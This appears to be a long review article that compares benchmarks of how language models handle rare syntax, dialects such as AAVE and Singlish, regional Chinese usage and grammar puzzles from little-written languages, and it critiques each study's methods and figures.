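On two further datasets, most scores fell again, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on antonyms rose by 23 points in a summarisation task. Such variety is not unusual. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found no overall trend in how a model's results on different out-of-distribution tests relate to one another. Shaib and colleagues also report that correlations between syntax and domain can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They acknowledge that their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also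 did not test reasoning models.

### Unfamiliar phrasing in mathematics problems

If models depend on familiar sentence patterns, rewriting a problem in a familiar pattern should help them solve it. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *Syntactic Blind Spots* on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a model got a word problem wrong, they found a similarly structured problem that it had solved and had a language model rewrite the failed problem to match. This raised accuracy by 4 to 12 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

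These gains are hard to interpret. Williamson and colleagues retried only the failed problems, so accuracy could not fall, whereas *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on both the original and the reworded version of every item. Some of the retried answers might have changed with any rewording, and the rewriting may have made the problems simpler as well as more familiar. A fair control would rewrite the same problems in an equally simple but unfamiliar pattern.

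The researchers also found that failed GSM8K problems had higher syntactic complexity. However, their measure includes total nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so it may partly reflect longer problems with more steps. Complexity cannot be the main explanation on another dataset, MultiArith, because the Granite model's failed problems were slightly less complex than the ones it solved, yet rewriting raised its accuracy by 15 points.

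### Tracing a pattern to the training data

The best evidence that models pick up such cues from ordinary training comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released all the data they used to turn a base model into an assistant. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Chunky Post-Training* that the data-extraction exercises in this data had a distinctive style, with headings such as "Context:" and requests for one-word answers. They rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70 per cent less on average, often skipping its reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on this data, barely changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

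About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false assumption in a question, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod when the question had the same form. In a second experiment, Murray and colleagues tested whether these examples were the cause by training new versions of the model with different numbers of them. Removing the examples, or adding questions of the same form with true assumptions, made the model less likely to reject true facts. The new versions still rejected more than 90 per cent of false assumptions.

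Unlike the disfluent prompts, these questions are clear and have correct answers, so the errors are real failures. But the questions don't isolate the part-of-speech template, because the word *invent* appears in every example and the restyled logic questions share whole phrases with the training data.

Newer models make similar mistakes. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that drew unwarranted contradictions. Of the 75 strongest candidates for each model, 52 per cent were genuine failures for Haiku 4.5, 23 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search kept the prompts most likely to cause failures, these figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The training data for these models is not public, so the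 researchers could not trace the errors to particular examples as they had for Tülu 3.

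## Dialects, regional varieties and altered wording: FLUKE and RegioZH

Language that is rare in a pretraining corpus can be everyday speech for millions of people. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, vocabulary and conventions. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of speakers at about 33 million. But people use AAVE more in conversation than in the articles, manuals and reference works that language models are trained on. If a model is less robust to AAVE, someone who writes in it is less likely to get a correct answer than someone who asks the same question in standard English. AAVE speakers can switch to standard English, but this takes effort that other users don't have to make.

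*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 80 per cent of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use Standard American English. Far fewer use a variety that is rare in training text, since the figure includes everyone who speaks British English. People who learned English as a second language can also get worse responses. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that 34 open models gave lower-quality responses to less fluent prompts. The effect was small. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale was associated with an extra 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of response quality.

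### How FLUKE alters a test

The benchmark FLUKE alters the items of existing tests, so that researchers can compare a model's answers to the same item in different wordings. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, use 17 kinds of change, including these:

| Kind of change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | fantastic | fantstic |
| Word formation | new | brand-new |
| Active to passive | Billy beat Tommy | Tommy was beaten by Billy |
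| Negation | They were afraid of the robots | They were seldom afraid of the robots |
| Names | Anna tried again | Dongxin tried again |
| Dialect (Singlish) | He would not say no | He dun wan say no |
| Casual style | no pleasure in watching a child suffer | no fun seeing a kid suffer |

FLUKE alters test items in several ways, including rewriting them in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. GPT-4o proposes each change, and the researchers discard proposals that alter too much of the text. Paid annotators then check the changes for four of the six tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting contradictions in dialogues, finding names, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They first judge whether each change is of the right kind and reads fluently. They accepted 93 per cent of the rewrites in a casual style but only half of the changes that added a prefix or suffix.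 In a second round, annotators answer the altered item without seeing the original answer, which shows whether the correct answer has changed. The researchers checked the answers themselves for the other two tasks, school mathematics and following instructions.

Take "Everyone loves dogs" as an item in the sentiment task, with *positive* as the correct answer:

- **Spelling:** "Evryone loves dogs" is still positive.
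- **Active to passive:** "Dogs are loved by everyone" is still positive.
- **Negation:** "No one loves dogs" is negative, so a model has to change its answer to stay correct.

FLUKE's score, called unrobustness, is the percentage of items on which changing the text switches a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a change to 100 items causes a model to lose eight correct answers and gain five, the score is 13, although accuracy falls by only three points. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the change lowered accuracy. When the researchers replaced familiar names with names from regions that are probably under-represented in training text, scores in the name-finding task averaged 25.8, mostly because the models found the new names more easily.

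### Which changes affect which models

The table shows unrobustness scores for the pronoun task, in which a model might have to say who *he* refers to in "Tony helped Jeff as he needed help". A lower score means the model is more robust.

| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Active to passive | 26.3 | 15.8 | 30.5 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
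| Negation | 21.4 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| Casual style | 19.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Singlish | 24.5 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |

Singlish affected about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers and hardly any of GPT-5's. Each score comes from only about 100 items, but this difference is too large to be due to chance. Singlish had much less effect in mathematics, with an average score of 3.0 across the five models.

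Negation was the most disruptive change in four of the six tasks. But negation is common in ordinary English, and adding it often changes the problem. One mathematics item says that a third of the girls in a class and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the altered version says that they are not. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute errors on such items to memorisation of the original problems. That is plausible for a public test, but a model could also make these errors because the new problem is harder.

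The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were generally steadier than the other three in mathematics, sentiment and the pronoun task. They were less steady at finding names, where DeepSeek R1 averaged 13.0 and the three non-reasoning models in the table averaged between 6.4 and 7.5. However, FLUKE ran the reasoning models at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness to the choice of each word, and the others at 0, which removes most of it. A reasoning model could therefore answer the same unaltered item differently on two occasions, and FLUKE would count the difference as a lack of robustness. Running the original items twice would show how much of DeepSeek R1's unsteadiness is unrelated to wording.

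Larger models were steadier up to a point. In mathematics, Llama 3.1's average score was 10.8 with 8 billion parameters, 4.2 with 70 billion and 5.5 with 405 billion. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. The negation scores fit that conclusion, falling only from 22 for the smallest model to 17 and 18 for the larger two. But the score for casual style fell from 16 to 6 with both larger models, even though rewriting a problem in casual English changes more than its surface.

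FLUKE does not measure how rare its altered forms are, and many, such as passives, are common. Singlish is the change in the table most relevant to rare features, if GPT-4o writes it as Singaporeans do.

### Dialect text from speakers, rules and models

Singaporean annotators accepted 86 per cent of the Singlish sentences they judged. They did not judge the mathematics items, one of which begins "Reggie, Lynn, and Paisley go running kaki". *Kaki* usually means a companion in Singlish, so GPT-4o appears to have misused the word.

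Lin and colleagues avoided such mistakes in their benchmark, ReDial, by hiring 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from existing tests of coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAVE speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and people who do not speak AAVE checked that they kept the essential information. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models the researchers tested in late 2024.

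| Model | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o's total loss of 11.6 points came from the 240 planning problems, which involve working out the time needed to complete a set of tasks. Its accuracy on these problems fell from 78.3 per cent in standard English to 31.2 per cent in AAVE. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 76.2 per cent in standard English and 66.2 per cent in AAVE. The smaller loss suggests that GPT-4o could interpret much of the AAVE text but often failed to use it when answering directly.

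The researchers also compared the speakers' text with two artificial substitutes. First, they added typing errors to the standard versions until the text was less predictable to the models than the AAVE. The larger models still did worse on the AAVE. Second, they used rules to insert features of AAVE grammar. Even at their densest, these features hurt performance less than the speakers' own writing did. One reason may be that speakers also changed phrases that no rule covered, such as replacing "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". Testing on rule-generated dialect can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

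Text written by speakers also has a weakness, because some rewritten problems may have become vaguer as well as less standard. In the same example, "wrap it up" is a looser instruction than "encode the answer". Having AAVE speakers solve both versions would show whether the rewritten ones are harder for people. Also, only one person rewrote each problem, and that person's habits may not be typical.

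Rules can also produce English that nobody uses. Oh and colleagues describe an earlier system that applied rules from a database of dialect grammar. For Irish English, it turned "Do you have any tips" into "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic. The system also missed everyday differences such as *hot press*, the Irish term for a linen closet, because the database covers grammar but not spelling or vocabulary.

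A model that relies on its own knowledge tends to make different mistakes. Oh and colleagues found that models gave Australians *aubergine*, although *eggplant* is the usual word in Australia, and gave Canadians the British spelling *organise*. Models can also exaggerate a regional variety. According to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026), when ChatGPT-4 rewrote an academic abstract in "Nigerian English", it borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin.

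High ratings from native speakers do not guarantee a fair test. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 tests in five varieties of English. Native speakers rated a sample of the rewrites for faithfulness, fluency and formality, and the average ratings were at least 6.02 out of 7. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 89 per cent in standard English, 60.9 in AAVE, 60.4 in Indian English, 60.1 in Jamaican English and 59.5 in Chicano English. These varieties differ greatly, so the similar scores suggest that something about the rewriting or the answer format lowered all four scores. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores rose to between 77 and 87 per cent.

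Artificial dialect can mislead in another way if researchers use it both to train a model and to test it. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained one model on real Korean dialect and others on rule-made dialect, then calculated how much of the improvement from real data the rule-made data could reproduce. For translating dialect into standard Korean, the untrained model scored 50.69, the best model trained on rule-made text 69.45 and the model trained on real text 80.14:

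(69.45 − 50.69) / (80.14 − 50.69) = 63.7 per cent

The rule-made training set was also three times as large as the real one. For writing in dialect, one score was based on a list of regional words, all of which the rules could insert. By that score, the rule-made data reproduced as much as 119 per cent of the improvement that came from real data. When Han kept a fifth of the words out of the rules and scored new models on those words alone, the share reproduced for dialect vocabulary fell from 91.8 to 8.1 per cent. Scores that did not depend on the list did not fall.

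### Identifying a dialect and understanding it

Oh and colleagues had native linguists approve the rules for their dialogues in nine national varieties of English. When they asked 17 models to identify the variety, the best scored about 70 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English only 33 per cent of the time and called it American almost as often.

The researchers argue that a model that cannot identify a dialect cannot reliably understand it. This is too strong in general, since a reader can follow a Canadian's message without knowing where it came from. It is more convincing for words whose meaning varies by region. If a British customer asks a shopping assistant for "red pants", the assistant should buy underwear, but it can't tell from the request alone that the customer is British.

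### RegioZH: five varieties of Chinese

In Singapore and Malaysia, the Chinese phrase *ti qiu*, literally "kick a ball", can mean a cup of Milo, a malted chocolate drink. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an item in which someone recalls always ordering a cup of *ti qiu* at the coffee shop as a child. The model has to identify any reply that shows a misunderstanding, such as one that calls the speaker naughty for kicking a ball indoors. Word frequency would not reveal this item's difficulty, because the words are common and only the meaning is regional.

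RegioZH has 2,607 items from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Three native speakers from each region wrote the items, and three linguists reviewed them. Most items have four options, one or more of which are correct, and a model must choose all the correct options and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

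| Region | Average of 11 models | Adjusted average | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 56.6 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 56.2 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 35.2 | 61.5 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 39.7 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 79.5 |

The models averaged 29.4 points lower on Singapore's items than on Taiwan's, while people scored only 3.9 points lower. Part of the models' gap comes from the scoring, because the regions differ in how many items have several correct options. The adjusted column shows the scores if every region had the same mix of items with one correct option and items with several. After this adjustment, the gap between Taiwan and Singapore falls to about 19 points, and Hong Kong ranks last.

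Hong Kong's average is low for a different reason than Singapore's. The Hong Kong items are mostly in Cantonese, which differs from Mandarin in grammar as well as vocabulary, so they are closer to a test of a separate language than of regional wording. DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly matched people on these items, while SEA-LION, a model designed for Southeast Asia, scored 8.5 per cent.

The wording of the questions may also contribute to the gap. In the published examples, the required replies show correct understanding for Taiwan but a misunderstanding for Singapore. If these examples are typical of the benchmark, the models may do worse on Singapore partly because its questions are worded in a harder way. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the examples from Malaysia also require misunderstandings and the models did much better there.

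Rarity is a likely cause of the errors, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the regional expressions occur in training text.

### Noticing a regional word and knowing its meaning

A model could fail on *ti qiu* because it overlooks the phrase or because it misinterprets it. To distinguish these causes, Zheng and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives each token in a text. They left out Hong Kong, where almost every word could count as regional. They also had the models explain their answers, and used three other models to judge whether each explanation interpreted every regional term correctly. The table shows the results for GLM-4-32B.

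| Measure | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to regional words, final layer | 0.0051 | 0.0038 |
| Probability given to the correct answer | 0.075 | 0.341 |
| Terms explained correctly, right answers (%) | 69.3 | 84.4 |
| Terms explained correctly, wrong answers (%) | 40.0 | 59.3 |

The model gave Singaporean words more attention than Taiwanese ones but explained them less accurately. Two other models showed the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models detect regional words but often fail to connect them with their local meanings.

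The attention scores are weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion, because a model may give weight to an unusual word without treating it as regional. The researchers also caution that attention does not prove understanding. The explanations are better evidence for the second half, but the models gave them after choosing an answer, so a wrong choice may have led to a wrong explanation.

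GLM-4-32B explained every regional term correctly in about half of the Mainland China items it got wrong. Items from Mainland China contain almost three regional terms on average, compared with about 1.6 in those from Singapore and Taiwan, so the model may have had trouble combining them.

Some errors also depend on the prompt's wording. Telling five of the models to act as experts in regional language raised accuracy in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. The average gain for Singapore was 3.8 points, which suggests that the models had learned some regional usage that the original prompt did not elicit, but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

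### Biased judgements about speakers

A model can interpret a dialect correctly and still be biased against its speakers. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had ten open-weight models assess the writers as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates, and measured how strongly the models associated each writer with words such as *reliable* or *shady*.

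Models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. The accuracy tests above would not detect this, because they need questions with correct answers, and there is no correct way to judge from someone's grammar whether they would be a reliable tenant. A model can also misread Nigerian Pidgin without associating its writers with negative stereotypes. Improving a model's accuracy on a dialect may therefore leave its bias against the dialect's speakers unchanged.

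Earlier research compared only Standard American English with AAVE, which differ both in prestige and in the racial identity that readers associate with them. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin differ in prestige but come from the same country, so comparing them helps separate the effect of prestige from that of perceived racial identity. Orji argues that any difference in a model's response must come from the dialect, because the sentences mean the same thing. This argument also requires the versions to match in politeness and formality, since a landlord might reasonably respond differently to a rude message than to a polite one.

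## Grammar of little-written languages: linguistics olympiad benchmarks

Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin share much of their vocabulary with English, which helps a model understand them. But most of the world's languages have so little text online that a model might fail to translate a sentence simply because the words were not in its training data. A linguistics puzzle avoids this problem by giving a few translated sentences in the prompt, which supply the necessary words and grammar. The solver has to work out the rules from these sentences and apply them to new examples.

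Here is a small invented puzzle:

- *Talo miku rena* means "The woman sees the dog".
- *Talo sopu beki* means "The child feeds the dog".
- *Rena sopu beki* means "The child feeds the woman".

The task is to translate "The dog sees the child". The first two sentences share only the word *talo*, and their translations share only the dog, so *talo* means "dog". The first and third share only *rena* and the woman, so *rena* means "woman", which leaves *miku* for "sees". The first sentence is therefore "dog sees woman" word for word, with the object first and the subject last. If the other sentences have the same order, *sopu* means "feeds", *beki* means "child", and the answer is *Beki miku talo*. A solver who used English word order would write *Talo miku beki*, which means "The child sees the dog". No major language normally puts the object first and the subject last.

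Real puzzles often combine several rules in one word. The UK AI Security Institute publishes an example from Beja, a language of north-east Africa, in which *kiidbil* means "he is not collecting" and *kitdibil* means "she is not collecting". The solver has to notice both the *t* and the change in the vowels.

### Linguini

Secondary-school students solve linguistic puzzles in the International Linguistics Olympiad. *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues, 2024) turns the contest's problems from 2003 to 2023 into a benchmark of 894 questions about 75 languages, most of which have very little text online. Depending on the question, a model must translate or match phrases, fill in missing word forms, or convert between digits and number words. An answer counts only if it matches the official one exactly.

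The best model in 2024, Claude 3 Opus, got 24 per cent of the questions right, and the best open model, Llama 3 70B, got 9 per cent. Without the example sentences, Claude 3 Opus scored 1 per cent, so it could rarely answer from memory alone. The examples may also have helped it recognise the language and draw on prior knowledge.

### LingOly-TOO

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the spelling of 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad to make remembered knowledge less useful. It removes the languages' names and swaps letters throughout each problem, producing up to six new versions of each. The original and rewritten problems contain 6,995 questions in total.

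The swaps have to preserve any pattern the solver needs. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. Random swaps would hide these vowel pairs, so the researchers kept each pair together. Two olympiad medallists checked a sample of the rewritten problems and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

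The best models scored about 59 per cent on the original puzzles, but the top score on the rewritten ones was 48 per cent, by GPT-5. Written reasoning helped; Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44 per cent on the rewritten puzzles with it and 30 per cent without.

LingOly-TOO also requires exact answers, because a nearly correct word can reflect a wrong rule. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, *kahma* means "iguana" and *kahmanama* means "your iguana", where "your" refers to several people. The possessive is formed by inserting *-mana-* into the noun. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which is two letters short but has the wrong form in the wrong place.

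Two further results show that knowledge of a language can inflate scores on the original questions. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8 per cent of the original questions right, but 2 per cent of the rewritten ones. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples. Rewriting also lowered scores most on problems in some widely spoken languages. Averaged across models, scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 57 on the Italian one.

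Memorised answers do not fully explain the drop in scores. The researchers tested four models on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, and all four still did worse on the rewritten versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, for example, fell from 25 to 15 per cent.

### The difficulty of unfamiliar spelling

Rewriting also makes a puzzle look stranger, so the drop may overstate how much models relied on knowledge. To measure this effect in people, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 English speakers either the original or a rewritten version of one of six easy puzzles. They spoke no other language, so they had little relevant knowledge to use, yet those given rewritten puzzles scored about 5.8 points lower. On the same six puzzles, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, and reasoning models' scores fell about as much as people's.

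For reasoning models, then, unfamiliar spelling might account for the whole loss on these six puzzles. The human estimate is uncertain, because most participants scored close to zero and a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.059). It also comes from puzzles in obscure languages, so it doesn't explain the much larger losses on Japanese or Finnish.

Models might also do worse with the new spelling because the tokenizer splits its unusual letter sequences into less useful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters, by putting dashes between the letters or making every letter a separate token. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

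| Input | Original | Rewritten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Neither change improved accuracy on the rewritten puzzles, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the gap. But the gap shrank when the original words lost their familiar tokens too. This could be because tokenisation is part of the cause, or because the dashes kept the model from recognising the language. The scores are too low to determine whether tokenisation contributes to the gap.

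Other evidence suggests that models have trouble finding the meaningful parts of words whose letters have been substituted. *DUET* (2026) presents a program that splits words into these parts. Adding its splits to the prompts for an older set of olympiad puzzles generally improved results more when the letters had been substituted than when they had not.

*Linguini* includes an earlier experiment of this kind, which is harder to interpret. Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues converted 16 problems into Cyrillic, Greek, Georgian and Armenian letters. Claude 3 Opus averaged 86 per cent in Latin letters and between 39 and 65 per cent in the other scripts. But they had chosen problems on which the model scored at least 75 per cent, so almost any change would probably have lowered the average. They also point out that on 13 of the 16 problems, the model did at least as well in one or more of the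 new scripts as in Latin letters. Some of those results could be luck, because the model had four chances to match its Latin score on each problem.

### Scores in 2026

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published LingOly-TOO scores. The closest evidence comes from *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), which used the problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad under an arrangement made while they were still secret. Members of the olympiad's jury graded five sets of answers, including explanations of the rules, much as they grade students' work. The table compares their marks with two automatic scores. The combined score is the geometric mean of exact match and a measure that gives credit for partly correct words.

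| Model | Exact match | Combined score | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 45.0 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1 | 52.2 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 35.8 | 45.2 | – |
| Best answers of four mid-sized open models | 23.2 | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| Winning entry in a contest for small models | 12.4 | 19.8 | 5.9 |

At the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among the 255 contestants, and Gemini 3.6 Flash would have won a silver medal. The olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* page lists only 14 gold medals. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, by yongzx, reports that GPT-5 Pro answered 8 of 98 questions correctly on the 2025 problems. The problems and grading differed, so the two results do not give a rate of improvement, but the low scores from 2024 and 2025 are clearly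 out of date.

Marking the explanations as well as the answers exposed further weaknesses. Gemini first gave an incorrect account of how Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, forms its colour terms, then gave the correct one when a later question asked about it directly. In the Komnzo problem, no model identified *-a-* as a separate part of verbs describing the less recent past. The models received each task in a problem separately, which may have encouraged inconsistent explanations.

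Prior knowledge of the languages seems to have made little difference. When Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues removed the languages' names and background information, Claude's combined score fell by 3 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 7, but neither change was statistically significant. The models could still have recognised the words, though when the researchers searched web collections for text in the five languages, they found less than a megabyte each for two and none for the other three.

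### Inferring a rule and remembering it

Solving a puzzle shows that a model can infer and apply an unfamiliar rule, but not that it handles rare English well. FreqBLiMP and the tests of *let alone* require a model to have learned the word or construction during training. A puzzle supplies the evidence in the prompt, and a pattern that is rare across the world's languages may appear in every sentence, as the object-first order does in the invented example. A model could solve that puzzle and still misread "I bought the apples fresh", where a more familiar meaning competes with the right one.

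A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because a model must both find a rule and apply it to solve a puzzle. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which uses invented tasks with features such as unusual word orders, cautions that an imperfect score doesn't prove that a model failed to represent the rule.

Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tested the first step separately in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*. They showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before nouns. The models often recognised the language. From 16 sentence pairs, Qwen3.6 named 59 per cent of the 195 languages, Gemma 4 66 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna 80 per cent. With up to 128 pairs, accuracy barely changed when the translations were shuffled so that they no longer matched the sentences,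 which suggests that the models were mostly remembering the grammar.

The researchers then replaced the letters, as in LingOly-TOO, and the two open models began to use the translations, but often by copying the grammar of the language the translations were in. In Hausa, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three". Qwen3.6 answered correctly with the original spelling, but with the letters replaced it matched the words to the English ones in order and answered that the numeral came first. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74 per cent of the languages with other word orders as verb-final, compared with 15 per cent without translations.

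Zhang and colleagues also tested 24 languages, in their original spelling, that none of the models could reliably identify. Neither open model did better than always choosing the most common answer worldwide. The medal-level olympiad scores came from different models, and from puzzles whose writers choose sentences that reveal the rules. Ordinary sentences may contain few useful examples of a given feature. Olympiad results are therefore weak evidence that a model could work out a language's grammar from whatever text exists.

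### Amount of text and rarity of the feature

A model that can't infer a language's grammar has to rely on what it learned in training. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) measures this knowledge using the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages. The models get a language's name but no sentences from it, and answer questions such as whether the language has a single word for both "hand" and "arm".

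GPT-4o, the best of three older models, averaged 36.7 per cent. Random guessing would score 23.4 per cent, and always choosing the most common value of each feature would score 53.9 per cent. Arčon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned broad patterns across languages but not finer details. But a model that had learned which values were most common, and chose them when uncertain, should have scored much higher than GPT-4o.

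Models tend to answer these questions more accurately for languages with more available text. GPT-4o scored 70 per cent on English and 25 per cent on Maricopa, a language of Arizona. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, its accuracy correlated at 0.73 with a six-level measure of digital resources. The correlation was only 0.23 across the full database, perhaps partly because many languages have so few recorded features that their scores are unreliable. The size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor of accuracy for all three models.

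The amount of text available in a language matters less in the puzzles. Linguini scores showed no clear trend with the number of speakers or Google results, apart from higher scores for a few well-resourced languages such as Catalan and Turkish. In the 2026 olympiad, the two models that reached medal level did worst on Yélî Dnye, although it had more text online than most of the other languages. Five languages are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with the puzzles supplying most of the information a solver needs.

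There is less evidence on rare grammatical features. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) had models construct languages to given specifications and found that they handled common grammatical patterns notably better than rare ones. This is direct evidence about rarity, but the models were following stated rules rather than inferring them. In the study by Arčon and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.23 on a measure that weights rare and common values equally, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 0.37. GPT-4o may therefore have trouble with rare values, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

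Similarity to English also complicates the question, because it was the third-best predictor of accuracy in that study and features that are rare worldwide are often absent from English. The invented puzzle could help separate the two effects if a second version put the same words in subject, object, verb order, which also differs from English but is common worldwide, as in Turkish and Japanese. No model would have been trained on text in either version, so a consistent difference in accuracy over many such pairs would point to the rarity of the word order as the cause.

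## How the benchmarks compare and the objections to them

White and Arase scored base models by sentence probability and found that very rare words lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points. On CxNLI, o1-preview scored 44 points lower on the second set of questions than on the first. Both results concern rare features of English, but the tests differ in many other ways, as the table shows for these and the other benchmarks.

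| Test | What is rare | How rarity was established | What stays constant | Scoring | Human comparison | Newest model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqBLiMP | Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Speer's frequency list | Grammatical contrast | Higher probability for the acceptable sentence | Three people, 720 pairs | Gemma 4 | 0.6–2.6 points |
| *Let alone* (2026) | Four related constructions | Counts in training text | Scene and adjectives | Change in preference between two follow-ups | – | Olmo 3 | 14.5 points between form and meaning (Olmo 3 7B) |
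| CxNLI | Less common meaning of a shared form | Assumed | Sentence pattern | Choice of three labels | Annotators lost 7 points | o1-preview | 21–44 points |
| CenterBench | Repeated nesting, implausible events | Earlier study of real texts (nesting only) | Depth of nesting | Match with an answer key | 24 people, eight sentences | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 30 points on easy questions at the deepest level, without reasoning |
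| Syntax and domain | A template paired with a new subject | Researchers chose the training examples | The fact | Correct completion | – | Llama 4 Maverick | 37–54 points (specially trained OLMo 2) |
| FLUKE, Singlish only | Singlish wording | Not measured | The item's meaning | Answers that switch between right and wrong | Annotators checked items | GPT-5 | 2.9–24.5% of answers (pronoun task) |
| RegioZH | Regional Chinese expressions | Not measured | Question format | All correct options and no others | People lost 3.9 points | GPT-5.1 | 29.4 points, about 19 after adjustment |
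| LingOly-TOO | Little-written languages, altered spelling | Researchers created the spelling | Reasoning required | Exact answer | People lost 5.8 points | GPT-5 | About 11 points between top scores |

Only some of the gaps in the last column compare common items with rare ones. The figure for *let alone* compares form with meaning, and FLUKE counts every answer that changes, including changes from wrong to right. A larger number therefore doesn't always mean a more serious weakness.

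### Why gaps of 2 and 44 points can both be right

Even closely related models can show very different gaps on different benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B lost 1.4 points on FreqBLiMP, while its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, lost 22 points between the two CxNLI sets, or 41 with three worked examples in the prompt.

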